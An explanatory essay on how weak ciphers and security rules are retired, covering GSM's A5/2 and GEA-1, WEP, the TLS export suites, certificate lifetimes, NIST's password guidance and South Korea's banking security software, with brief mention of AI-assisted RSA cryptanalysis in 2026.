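Retirement dates rest on forecasts of how quickly attacks will improve, and in autumn 2026 AI systems began to find improvements. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, found two ways to make 1024-bit RSA easier to attack, one by forging signatures and the other by factoring keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). The gains were modest. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security site, gives a 3.5-fold cut in computation and four billion queries for one forged signature. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

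These findings did not change any date in the federal timetable. NIST had disallowed 1024-bit keys for new signatures almost 13 years earlier, and its 2030 and 2035 dates for longer keys are based on the threat from quantum computers. In September an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Dated retirement worked well here, because NIST had told agencies to stop relying on 1024-bit keys long before attackers came close to breaking them.

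In early December, Anthropic published research by one of its models on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the most important of the new post-quantum standards. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The replacement for RSA could therefore go out of date sooner than its designers expected. NIST (2026) replied on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them, and said the projections behind such plans urgently needed to be re-evaluated.

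A day earlier, the NSA had also told operators of national security systems to speed up. Its guidance allows larger versions of some older algorithms as a stopgap but leaves out P-256, one of the most widely used elliptic curves. As Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA does not claim in the guidance that anyone has broken the algorithms it tells operators to remove, none of which it had approved for these systems.

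Google's Chrome browser then set a much earlier date than NIST's timetable, which would allow P-256 until the end of 2035. From 15 March 2027, Chrome plans to reject a website's certificate if any certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for a site's identity) used a P-256 key in the chain of approval. Hurst (2026) calculates in *Where else does P-256 live?* that this gives the web about fifteen weeks. Chrome can move quickly because a website that ignores its deadline loses visitors the same day. Browser makers have used the same power to retire old versions of TLS, the web's encryption protocol.

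Other users of P-256 cannot move so quickly. American telephone companies sign caller ID information to show that a number is genuine, and 16 of the 19 root keys that anchor this system use P-256. Hurst found that all 16 run until 2035 or later. The only signature method that the technical standard requires every company to support uses P-256, and until a revision in September 2025 the companies' certificates could not hold any other kind of key. A company that now gets a certificate for a stronger curve still cannot use it for the required signatures until every company that sends or checks calls adds support for a second method. The organisation that manages the internet's root directory of domain names intends to create its first P-256 key on 30 April 2027, about six weeks after Chrome's deadline, under a plan written before Chrome's announcement.

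## Encryption in mobile phones, Wi-Fi and web browsers

A federal agency that gives up an old cipher mainly has to change its own equipment. But a mobile phone must work on hundreds of companies' networks, and a web browser must open millions of websites, so dropping a cipher can cut users off from networks or sites that still need it. Designers usually handle this through negotiation, in which two machines compare the ciphers they support and settle on one. Negotiation makes it easy to add a stronger cipher, but removing a weak one is much harder. On both phones and the web, weak ciphers endangered even people whose equipment was set to favor a strong one.

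### Two ciphers for GSM

GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile phone standard, encrypts calls between the phone and the base station with a family of ciphers called A5. The first, now known as A5/1, dates from 1987. Governments restricted exports of strong encryption, so the designers later added A5/2, a deliberately weaker cipher that operators could use anywhere. Most phones supported both, because a customer might roam onto a network that had only A5/2.

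The industry kept both designs secret until 1999, when a researcher reconstructed them from a phone. Cryptographers attacked A5/2 the same year, but an eavesdropper using their method had to know how two fragments of a conversation, six seconds apart, differed. In August 2003, *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication*, by Barkan, Biham and Keller, described an attack that didn't require this knowledge. It needed only a few dozen milliseconds of encrypted radio traffic, and after a one-time preparation of just over five hours, a personal computer could find the key in less than a second. The attack worked because GSM phones add error-correcting redundancy before they encrypt, which gives an attacker mathematical relations among the hidden bits, whatever people are saying.

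The discovery also affected operators that did not use A5/2, because GSM phones still accepted it and used the same session key with whichever cipher the network chose. An attacker posing as the network could tell a phone to use A5/2, recover the key, and read traffic that the real network had encrypted with A5/1. The attack also worked against A5/3, a much stronger cipher that the industry had just adopted. An attacker could even record a call and decrypt it this way years later. Barkan and colleagues also noticed that phones sent the list of ciphers they supported without any protection, so an attacker between the phone and the network could remove ciphers from it.

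### Four years to remove A5/2

The GSM Association, the operators' trade body, acknowledged in *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004) that most GSM operators worldwide used A5/2 because of export controls. It had considered technical repairs, such as using spare bits in the authentication message to control the choice of cipher, but thought that removing A5/2 would be quicker. It already had permission to export A5/1 more widely, expected phones and networks to need only a software change, and proposed to finish the removal by the end of 2005. It recommended A5/1 as a cipher with no published attacks, although Barkan and colleagues had already cited four papers attacking A5/1 and added an attack of their own.

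The removal took until mid-2007. *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, by the open-source mobile developers at Osmocom, reconstructs the delay from the minutes of standards meetings. In July 2006 some manufacturers did not want to drop A5/2 because some operators still used it, and the association was still trying to persuade operators, mainly in North America, to drop it. *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm in GSM* (2010) calls this resistance strange, since US operators should always have had access to A5/1.

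Manufacturers and operators each had a reason to wait for the other. If a manufacturer dropped A5/2 first, its phones would be unable to encrypt calls on some networks. Operators gained little by upgrading first, while their customers' phones still accepted A5/2.

In September 2006 the association tried to end the stalemate by declaring that leaving calls unencrypted was better than using A5/2. It was right, because A5/2 hardly protected a call, and using it exposed a key that might protect other calls. Some members worried that phones would alarm customers by displaying a warning during unencrypted calls. The association pointed out that operators could turn the warning off through a setting on the SIM card. More usefully, it backed certification tests to check that new phones no longer had A5/2. In July 2007 it closed the project, and 3GPP, the body that maintains the mobile standards,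 approved a ban on A5/2 in phones.

Introducing the stronger cipher, A5/3, took even longer. Its specification came out in May 2002, with a target of October 2004 for support in phones and networks. In May 2007 the association complained that there was still virtually no support. Osmocom records a successful test with ten handsets on a live Swiss network in November 2009. A month later researchers released tables that made A5/1 practical to break, which left phones that accepted A5/1 open to the same kind of downgrade attack as before. The GSM specifications had always left room for new ciphers, but some network equipment needed new hardware to run them. The standards group did not begin work on requiring software updates until 2009.

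### GEA-1, a weak cipher that nobody used

GSM's data service, GPRS, gave many people their first mobile internet connection and had its own ciphers. A group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, designed the first, GEA-1, in 1998. Six organisations spent 429 working days on it. One requirement was that manufacturers should generally be able to export it. GEA-1 has a 64-bit key.

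Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) obtained the secret design of GEA-1 from an anonymous source and reported in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* that its real strength was about 40 bits. GEA-1 turns the key into a 64-bit seed, which fills three registers, A, B and C, of 31, 32 and 33 bits. The way the seed is loaded limits A and C together to 2^40 starting states, although their combined 64 bits should allow close to 2^64. An attacker with a large table prepared in advance can try all 2^40 on ordinary hardware. The flaw cuts the work by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million.

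The researchers tried a million random alternatives for the two registers, and none came close to losing as much strength. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), Beierle compares the odds of such an accident to those of getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row. Export rules probably explain the weakness. A French decree of 1998 relaxed the controls on using and importing ciphers that an attacker could break in 2^40 trials, which is exactly the strength of GEA-1. But nobody has published the limits that ETSI's designers had to meet, so the link to export rules is an inference. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, likewise write only that the designers "presumably" hid the weakness on purpose.

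ETSI banned GEA-1 from phones in 2013, yet every phone that Beierle and colleagues tested still supported it, including an iPhone and a Samsung Galaxy from 2018. In a survey of 100 operators worldwide, none preferred GEA-1, while 58 preferred GEA-3, 38 no encryption and four GEA-2. But an attacker with a fake base station could order a phone to use GEA-1 and so recover the key to an earlier session that GEA-3 had protected. Attackers had been able to do much the same with A5/2.

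The ban probably failed because nobody checked whether manufacturers followed it. The industry had planned certification tests for the removal of A5/2 while that removal was still under way. But tests for GEA-1 became available only in January 2021, after the researchers had reported their findings. Until then, no certification test would have caught a manufacturer that left the old code in place. ETSI has since decided that phones should also drop GEA-2, which takes about 2^45 steps to break. The researchers consider the remaining danger small, because most traffic now travels over 4G networks and websites add their own encryption.

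### Wi-Fi's WEP

Wi-Fi's first encryption method, WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy), supported only one cipher, RC4, so devices could not negotiate a different one. The IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, included WEP in the original 1997 standard, with a 40-bit key to suit US export rules. In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed how to recover the key by listening to enough traffic, and free software that did so soon followed. Longer keys helped little, because the fault lay in how WEP combined the key with a short number that changed from packet to packet. Millions of devices had chips designed for RC4, so in 2003 manufacturers introduced a stopgap, WPA, that much of the older hardware could run after a software update. A proper replacement based on AES followed in 2004 and became compulsory for certified Wi-Fi products in 2006. The card-payment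 industry allowed shops with existing WEP networks to keep them until June 2010, nine years after the attack was published.

### How a browser and a website agree on a cipher

The web's encryption protocol began as SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), which the browser company Netscape designed in the mid-1990s. The IETF took it over and renamed it TLS (Transport Layer Security). Browsers and servers negotiate two things. The version number identifies the edition of the protocol. The cipher suite is a named combination of methods, for example Diffie-Hellman to agree on a key, RSA to sign messages and AES to encrypt data. Under TLS 1.2, a connection using Diffie-Hellman opens like this:

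1. The browser sends the highest version it supports, a random number and a list of cipher suites.
2. The server chooses a version and one suite from the list, and replies with its choices and a random number of its own.
3. The server sends its certificate and a signed message with its half of the key exchange.
4. The browser checks the certificate and the signature, then sends its own half. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys.
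5. Each side uses the new keys to send a checksum of all the messages so far. If somebody has altered a message on the way, the checksums disagree and the connection fails.

GSM had no equivalent of the fifth step, which should reveal whether anyone has shortened the browser's list. But an attacker who can work out the keys before the connection times out can also forge the checksums, so the protection against downgrades depends on the weakest suite that both sides will accept.

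### Export suites and the attacks of 2015

*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) traces the history of the "export" cipher suites in SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0, which limited RSA keys and Diffie-Hellman primes to 512 bits to comply with US export rules. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, the US government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the IETF deprecated the suites in TLS 1.1 in 2006. But the code stayed in the libraries that browsers and servers use, and many servers kept accepting export suites to support old browsers. This seemed harmless because modern browsers never requested them.

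FREAK, an attack that researchers announced in March 2015, showed that servers' continued support for export suites could be exploited. An attacker between the browser and the server replaced the browser's request for an ordinary suite with a request for an export suite. The server replied with a weak but properly signed key, and a bug in several libraries made browsers accept it even though they had not requested it. Breaking a key took hours, but many servers reused the same one for days.

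The bug arose partly because TLS had so many options. The standard set out a separate sequence of messages for each type of connection and left programmers to combine them. Beurdouche and colleagues tested eight libraries and found serious faults of this kind in six. Some of these faults had gone unnoticed for years.

Logjam, which followed in May 2015, did not need a bug in the browser's software. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that the server's signed message in step 3 did not include the name of the suite, so a browser could mistake an export-grade key exchange for an ordinary one with a short prime. Of the popular sites that allowed the export suite, 92% used one of two 512-bit primes, both supplied with common server software. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.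 Sharing a prime is safe while it is long enough, but once it is too short, one large computation exposes every site that uses it.

The shares of sites at risk come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) for FREAK and from Adrian and colleagues for Logjam:

| Websites and servers | At risk from FREAK, 3 March 2015 | At risk from Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted sites among the million most popular | 9.6% | 8.4% |
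| All servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |

More than a third of trusted servers still accepted a weakened form of RSA fifteen years after the legal reason for it had ended. These figures measure exposure, not actual attacks. An attacker also had to get between the browser and the server and, for FREAK, find a browser with the bug.

In Durumeric and colleagues' last update, the share of trusted servers at risk from FREAK had dropped to 6.5%, but the share of popular sites at risk had dropped only to 8.5%. The uneven fall suggests that a few large hosting companies changed a setting on many machines at once, while most individual site owners did nothing. Without waiting for site owners, browser makers fixed the bug behind FREAK and, after Logjam, made browsers reject short primes.

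### Retiring whole versions

The IETF has banned four of the six versions of the protocol:

| Version | Published | Banned by the IETF |
|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | March 2011 |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | June 2015 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | March 2021 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | March 2021 |
| TLS 1.2 | 2008 | Still permitted |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | Still permitted |

The IETF took 16 years to ban SSL 3.0 after releasing its replacement, TLS. RFC 7568, *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015), imposed the ban and explains why the IETF could not simply repair the older protocol. Engineers had fixed several flaws in TLS with extensions, optional fields that a browser can add to its first message. SSL 3.0 had no extensions, so the same fixes could not work there. The ban came eight months after Google researchers published POODLE, an attack that forced browsers back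 to SSL 3.0.

RFC 8996, which banned TLS 1.0 and 1.1, largely confirmed what browser makers had already done. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would drop both versions in the first half of 2020. Only about 0.5% of Chrome's connections still used either version. But Mozilla temporarily turned them back on in March 2020 because some government websites with COVID-19 information still depended on them.

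The card payment industry delayed its deadline by two years. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the large card companies founded, writes security rules that shops must follow under their contracts with banks. In April 2015 it told shops to stop using SSL and TLS 1.0 by 30 June 2016. That December it moved the date to 30 June 2018, after merchants, banks and payment processors described the difficulties. As conditions of the extension, new systems could not rely on the old versions, shops that still used them needed a written plan for moving, and companies that handled payments for others had to offer a modern version by the original date. Payment terminals could stay on the old versions even after 2018 if their operators could show that known attacks did not affect them. The first deadline had given shops only 14 months, which was probably too short for equipment they expect to keep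 for years.

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, after four years and 28 drafts. It removed many options, including RC4, triple DES, data compression and Diffie-Hellman primes chosen by the server. It also removed the old method of sending keys encrypted with RSA, which allowed anyone who later stole a server's private key to decrypt years of recorded traffic. Some banks objected to this last change because they relied on the old method to inspect traffic inside their own networks, and ETSI published a variant for them. TLS 1.3 defined five cipher suites, compared with more than 300 for earlier versions. The server now signs the whole negotiation, including the browser's original list of cipher suites, which closes the gap that Logjam exploited.

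A new version of TLS cannot remove anything from the old ones, and TLS 1.2 is still in use. A server that supports TLS 1.3 therefore puts a fixed marker in its random number whenever it agrees to use an older version. If an attacker has forced the downgrade, an up-to-date browser can tell from the marker that the server supports TLS 1.3, and it ends the connection.

### Why unused flexibility stops working

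TLS was designed to let browsers and servers adopt new versions at different times. The browser sends the highest version it supports, and an older server is supposed to reply with its own highest version. But new versions appeared so rarely that many server programmers never tested how their software handled an unfamiliar version number, and their servers closed the connection instead of replying. Browser makers worked around this by making browsers retry with older versions, and the POODLE attack exploited those retries.

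In trials of TLS 1.3, roughly 3% of servers failed in this way. Middleboxes, such as the firewalls and filters that companies place between their users and the internet, caused more trouble because neither the browser maker nor the website controlled them. In early 2017 Google had to switch TLS 1.3 off in Chrome after the protocol cut off devices behind one manufacturer's filters, including Chromebooks in a Maryland school district.

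The IETF worked around the problem by disguising the new version as TLS 1.2. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the original version field and uses an extension to list the versions it supports. The original field remains, but the IETF can no longer use it to introduce new versions.

To keep the same thing from happening to the extension, browsers now deliberately include meaningless values in it. David Benjamin, an engineer at Google, devised the method, called GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility), and the IETF published it as RFC 8701 in January 2020. It reserves a set of values that will never be given a meaning. A browser adds some of them at random to its lists of versions, cipher suites and extensions, and a correct server ignores them. A faulty server fails as soon as its maker tests it with a current browser, when the fault is still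 easy to fix. GREASE can't stop a careless programmer from writing a server that ignores only the reserved values and rejects every other unfamiliar one. It also can't help with parts of the protocol that have no room for dummy values.

Two other IETF documents give more general advice. RFC 7696, which Russ Housley wrote in 2015, recommends that a protocol identify its ciphers by number, so that engineers can add a cipher without redesigning the rest of the protocol. It also recommends requiring all software that uses the protocol to support at least one strong cipher, and naming that cipher in a separate document that is easier to revise. Housley warns against offering too many ciphers, and against keeping weak ones so that old equipment still works.

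In RFC 9170, published in 2021, Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly argue that the ability to change a protocol survives only if people use it often. The two documents conflict somewhat, because engineers get less practice at changing a protocol that has few options. GREASE partly resolves this conflict by using dummy values to exercise the negotiation without adding a real cipher that someone could attack.

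### Web certificates that expire sooner

Certificates give website owners regular practice in replacing things, because every certificate has an expiry date. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers vote on common rules, has repeatedly shortened the longest lifetime that a new website certificate may have:

| For certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
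| July 2012 | 60 months |
| April 2015 | 39 months |
| March 2018 | 825 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Apple proposed the last three steps, and the forum adopted them in April 2025 with no votes against. The cut to 398 days had been more contentious. Most certificate authorities voted against a similar limit in 2019, and the proposal failed. A few months later Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject longer-lived certificates anyway, and the authorities had to comply.

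Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key, since browsers do not reliably detect certificates that an authority has cancelled early. They also speed up changes of algorithm. If certificates can last five years, a site may still be using a weak algorithm five years after authorities stop issuing certificates that use it. With a 47-day limit, a new issuing rule reaches every website within seven weeks.

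The main purpose of the 47-day limit, though, is to make people automate renewal. It allows monthly replacement with about two weeks to spare, which few organisations will want to do by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has issued free 90-day certificates through automatic software since 2015. The burden falls mainly on owners of equipment that cannot renew its own certificate, such as older printers and network devices. A missed renewal can make a website unreachable for most visitors. The schedule gave these owners almost four years' notice and two intermediate steps at which to find out what breaks.

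The limit covers websites' certificates but not certificate authorities' own certificates, which can last a decade or more. The P-256 keys that Chrome plans to reject from March 2027 belong to the authorities, so a 47-day limit on website certificates would not have retired them.

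## Password rules and South Korea's banking software

Browser makers can retire a weak cipher by updating their own software, but no one can do that with a security rule that auditors check or that companies have built their websites around. In 2004 NIST published a way of scoring passwords that rewarded capital letters and symbols, and it did not advise against requiring them until 2017. South Korea made its banks and their customers use special security software, and most of the largest banks kept requiring it after the legal requirement ended in 2015.

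### How NIST scored a password

*Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2004), known as SP 800-63, told federal agencies how to check people's identity online and defined four levels of assurance. At Level 1 an attacker could have no more than one chance in 1,024 of guessing a password during its lifetime, and at Level 2 no more than one in 16,384, according to Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005). To show that it met these limits, an agency had to estimate how hard its users' passwords were to guess.

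Appendix A of the guideline supplied a formula. It scored passwords in bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability in which each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities:

| Feature | Bits |
|---|---|
| First character | 4 |
| Characters 2 to 8 | 2 each |
| Characters 9 to 20 | 1.5 each |
| Further characters | 1 each |
| A rule requiring capitals and non-letters | 6 |
| A check against a large dictionary | Up to 6 |

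An eight-character password with a capital and a symbol therefore scored 4 + 14 + 6 = 24 bits. For a password of *H* bits, Level 2 allowed an attacker 2^(*H*−14) guesses, which is 1,024 in this case. If a system allowed ten wrong guesses a day, an attacker would use these up in 102 days, so an agency that made people change their passwords every 90 days would pass, and one that made them do so every year would fail. Symbols and frequent changes were easy ways to get a better result, though the formula required neither. A 12-character password with no symbols also scored 24 bits, but few administrators chose that option.

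The formula rested on thin evidence. Its values for each character came from the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimates of how predictable English text is. The guideline said that "we do not have much data on the passwords users choose". It also called the benefit of capitals and symbols "probably modest", yet the six-bit bonus let an attacker make 64 times as many guesses. Burr told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he had asked NIST's computer administrators for real passwords to study and they had refused.

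### How the rules spread

The guideline applied only to federal agencies, but many other organisations copied it. The US Railroad Retirement Board wrote the Level 2 limit into its own policy. Universities used the formula. In *Password scheme design tool*, Woodbeck (2011) shared a NIST spreadsheet for scoring passwords with a mailing list for university identity managers. The spreadsheet had been saved before NIST took it off its website. Earlier that year Tim Polk, one of the guideline's three authors, had called the current edition "quite out of date", according to Route Fifty's *Options expand for online authentication* (2011). NIST published a revision that December. Morgan (2011), in *Password scheme design tool*, told the same list that the revision was twice as long and still had an appendix full of material about password entropy.

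The US Defense Department recommended the older custom, forced password changes, in 1985, when an attacker might have needed months to work through the possible passwords. The payment card industry later put both customs into its contracts. From 2004, its security standard required passwords of at least seven characters, with letters and digits, and a new one every 90 days. These rules suited auditors, who could check them by looking at a settings page. Auditors would have had to try guessing a company's passwords to find out how easily an attacker could guess them.

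### Testing the scores on 32 million passwords

In December 2009 an attacker stole 32 million passwords from RockYou, which made applications for social networks, and someone posted them online. Researchers could now test the formula on passwords that people had really chosen. Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), shuffled the list and divided it into 32 parts of a million passwords each. They used five parts to rank passwords by popularity, then attacked a different part by trying the most popular first. For each minimum length, the table shows how many passwords they found with the number of guesses that the formula allowed:

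| Minimum length | Guesses at Level 1 | Passwords found | Guesses at Level 2 | Passwords found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | 3.21% | 4 | 0.98% |
| 8 | 256 | 6.04% | 16 | 2.19% |
| 9 | 724 | 7.19% | 45 | 2.92% |
| 10 | 2,048 | 7.12% | 128 | 2.63% |

If the formula had been right, the attack would have found about 0.1% of passwords at Level 1 and 0.006% at Level 2. The actual shares were 33 to 74 times higher at Level 1 and 160 to 480 times higher at Level 2. Raising the minimum length mostly increased the share found, because the number of guesses allowed under the formula grew by more than the added length justified.

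The formula treated every password as if a computer had picked it at random, so every guess was equally likely to succeed. But many people choose the same few passwords, such as "123456", and an attacker tries those first. The formula also underestimated the strength of less common passwords. It implied that 50,000 guesses would find 76% of passwords with seven or more characters, but the attack found just over 25%. Weir and colleagues concluded that no change to the bit values could fix this.

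Composition rules helped less than the formula assumed because people follow them in predictable ways. Among passwords of seven or more characters that contained digits, 64% had the digits at the end. An attacker could find 11% of the passwords that mixed digits with other characters just by adding "1" to the end of each guess. In 89% of seven-letter strings that contained capitals, people capitalised either every letter or only the first.

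Banning common passwords worked much better. With no banned list, four guesses found 0.98% of the passwords with seven or more characters. After the researchers banned the 50,000 most popular passwords, 256 guesses found only 0.058%, though that was still almost ten times the Level 2 limit.

RockYou did not enforce one set of rules, so the researchers had to pick out passwords that happened to satisfy each rule. People may also choose better passwords for a bank or an employer than for a games site. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain errors of this size. Kelley (2012) avoided the first problem by using 12,000 passwords that volunteers had created under set rules. A rule that required 16 characters and nothing else gave excellent resistance to guessing compared with the other rules tested.

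### Guessing the next password from the last

Forced password changes are supposed to lock out a thief who has already stolen a password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). The University of North Carolina gave them 51,141 password hashes (the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords) from 10,374 closed accounts. The account owners had to choose a new password every three months, with at least one letter, one digit and one symbol.

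The researchers first cracked as many hashes as they could, which gave them at least one earlier password for 7,752 accounts. Their program then learned from four-fifths of these accounts which small changes people make most often, such as replacing "tar!heel1" with "tar!heel2". It applied these changes to the old passwords in the remaining fifth, starting with the most promising changes.

The program applied up to three alterations in a row from a list of 534 and found a later password in 41% of accounts, taking less than three seconds on average for each one it found. This assumes the attacker has a copy of the new hash and can make unlimited guesses. An attacker who has to type guesses into a login page would succeed in about 13% of accounts within five tries and 18% within ten. Zhang and colleagues also report that an attacker could break into 17% of accounts with an average of under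 five guesses per successful attack.

These figures are somewhat too high for the university as a whole, because the study left out about a quarter of the accounts, mostly those whose passwords the researchers could not crack. If the attack had failed on all the omitted accounts, its success rate would have been about 31% instead of 41%. Even so, a security measure that fails within seconds for about a third of stolen passwords is weak, and this one requires every user to choose a new password four times a year.

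The study also ranked the accounts by their NIST scores. The attack succeeded against 54% of the lowest-scoring fifth and 22% of the next fifth, but against 40% to 44% of the three highest-scoring fifths. This may be because people who have worked to memorise a complicated password are reluctant to start again, so they change one character, though the researchers thought this needed more testing. If the explanation is right, composition rules made forced changes less useful.

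### NIST reverses its advice

NIST dropped the scoring formula in SP 800-63B, published in June 2017, and set a minimum length of eight characters. MyBroadband's *NIST Analyst* reproduces the wording on further rules: "No other complexity requirements for memorized secrets SHOULD be imposed." NIST also advised against periodic password changes unless there was evidence that someone had stolen the password. Burr, by then retired, told *The Wall Street Journal* that August that he regretted much of what he had done.

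In NIST's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Secure Ideas (2018), a security company, pointed out that the advice against periodic password changes was a "should", while agencies had to reject common or stolen passwords and limit the rate of guessing. An agency could therefore keep its 90-day rule and still conform if it added the new protections. *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, from ISACA, an association of auditors, noted that users could also go on choosing much the same passwords as before, because the new rules encouraged long phrases but required only eight characters.

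The fourth revision, SP 800-63-4, closed both gaps in 2025. Organisations that follow it "shall not" impose composition rules or require periodic changes. The second draft, which Schneier quotes in *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*, had required eight characters and recommended 15. The final edition requires 15 where the password is the only check on a person's identity, and eight where the person must also use something else, such as a code from a phone. NIST explains in an appendix that it now judges passwords mainly by length because entropy is hard to estimate for passwords people choose themselves. The ban on composition rules came 21 years after the 2004 formula and 15 years after the experiments.

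Many organisations have been slower. Researchers at Princeton University checked 120 of the most popular English-language websites and reported in 2022 that 45% still required particular types of character, while 75% failed to block the most common passwords. Only 13% followed all the recommended practices. Forced password changes are harder to count, since they mostly affect employees and few employers publish their policies. Microsoft removed forced changes from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. The card industry's current standard still requires a change every 90 days where a password is the only check, unless the company continuously assesses the risk of each login. It also requires both letters and digits, so a business that must satisfy both documents cannot apply one password rule everywhere.

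### SEED, the signature law and ActiveX

South Korea had a good reason to design its own security for online banking, because US export controls in the 1990s limited browsers sold abroad to 40-bit and later 56-bit encryption keys. In 1998 a government agency developed SEED, a cipher built much like DES but with a 128-bit key. No browser supported it, so banks had to give their customers a plug-in, an extra program that works inside the browser.

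The Digital Signature Act of 1999 gave some electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones. To make one, a customer needed a certificate from a government-approved authority. Twenty banks offered services with these certificates by the end of 2000, and in 2002 the certificates became compulsory for online banking and much online shopping. Customers usually kept the certificate and its secret key as files on their own computers. Ordinary web pages cannot read such files, so banks used ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a web page run programs with access to the rest of the computer. ActiveX worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows.

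The United States relaxed its export rules in 2000, so the original reason for a separate system soon disappeared. But South Korea kept adding its own layers on top of the browser's encryption, as *South Korea's online security dead end* (Palant, 2023) recounts. In 2005 a thief used a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, to steal the password to a customer's certificate and take money from the account. Regulators responded in 2006 by requiring security software, including firewalls and programs to block keyloggers. Banks delivered most of this software through ActiveX as well.

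### What the plug-ins achieved

Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011) concluded in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* that the software was "at best a modest improvement", although it seemed to offer more protection than banks provided elsewhere. Digital signatures depend on keeping the secret key safe, but in a 2008 government survey of 849 people, only 1.8% kept theirs on a secure device such as a smart card. For everyone else, a thief needed only a copy of the key file and its password. Two hackers in China stole 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts this way. The firewall ran only during a banking session, so malicious software could send out what it had collected after the customer logged off.

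The paper also reports a January 2010 survey of 401 volunteers. Of the 80 who had used both Korean and foreign online banks, 70% preferred the foreign ones. More than two-thirds of those who had used Korean services felt uncomfortable with them always or most of the time, and the most common complaint was poor compatibility with web standards. The 80 who had used both were probably younger and better educated than most customers. Still, the Korean system had clear drawbacks, since Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the Korean market and people could not bank on an iPhone.

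Kim and colleagues recommended that regulators require banks to ensure that customers do not lose money to fraud, but let the banks choose how. South Korea had already done part of this. InfoSec News' *Lawmakers* (2005) reported that financial firms were refusing to compensate victims of hacking. Under *Regulation on Supervision of Electronic Financial Transactions Taking Effect January 1, 2007* (2007), from the FSC, the country's financial regulator, firms had to pay unless the customer had been grossly negligent or dishonest. But the regulator kept prescribing methods, such as one-time codes and secure devices for entering PINs, so banks were liable for thefts without being free to choose how to prevent them.

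The prescribed methods did not stop the thefts. *Why Was Hana Vulnerable to Hacking?* (Kim, 2009) described the loss of 21 million won, about $15,000, from a Hana Bank customer's account. Police believed an international gang had breached her computer. The hackers easily got past the bank's protection, which included public-key cryptography.

### Repeal in stages

Banks began to support other browsers before the law changed. *Online banking wiggles out of Microsoft chokehold* (Kim, 2010) reports that Woori Bank opened its service to Firefox, Chrome, Safari and Opera in July 2010. Political pressure came partly from foreign shoppers, who could not get a Korean certificate. In March 2014 President Park Geun-hye complained that Chinese fans of a Korean television drama could not buy the coat its heroine wore.

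In 2015 the government ended the legal requirements to use an approved certificate for online banking and to install security programs. Microsoft released its Edge browser the same year, without ActiveX. On 10 December 2020 an amendment to the signature law removed the special status of the approved certificates, which now compete with private ones under a new name. South Korea was slower to accept alternatives to SEED, its domestic cipher. According to a 2024 news report, it would accept AES, the cipher most of the world had used for two decades, only from 2026.

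### The software that banks still require

The programs survived the repeal in a new form. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) explains how they now work. When a customer opens a bank's website, a script on the page tries to contact a program on the customer's computer. If nothing replies, the site sends the customer to a download page. Once installed, the program starts with the computer and runs all the time, waiting for instructions from web pages. It can do things that browsers deliberately prevent web pages from doing. KAIST's announcement of the study, *In South Korea, Mandatory Financial Security Software Becomes a Backdoor* (2025), says that South Korea mandates the software, but the companies themselves now require it. Of 17 leading banks, 11 would not let customers log in without it.

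The researchers examined seven of these programs. They watched how bank websites communicated with them, took the code apart, and used automated tools to send malformed data until something crashed. They found 19 flaws, some of them in the protective features themselves:

- Programs that block keyloggers intercept each keystroke, encrypt it and pass it to the bank's page. In two of them, a malicious page could turn the encryption off or choose a key it already knew, and then read whatever the customer typed, even in other applications.
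- All seven programs told the computer to trust website certificates signed by the program's maker. One installer contained the maker's secret signing key, which the researchers extracted and used to forge a certificate for google.com. Five of the seven left this trust in place after the customer removed the program.
- A flaw in one program let a malicious web page install software on the customer's computer.
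- Three programs revealed the customer's legal name to web pages, even in the browser's private mode.

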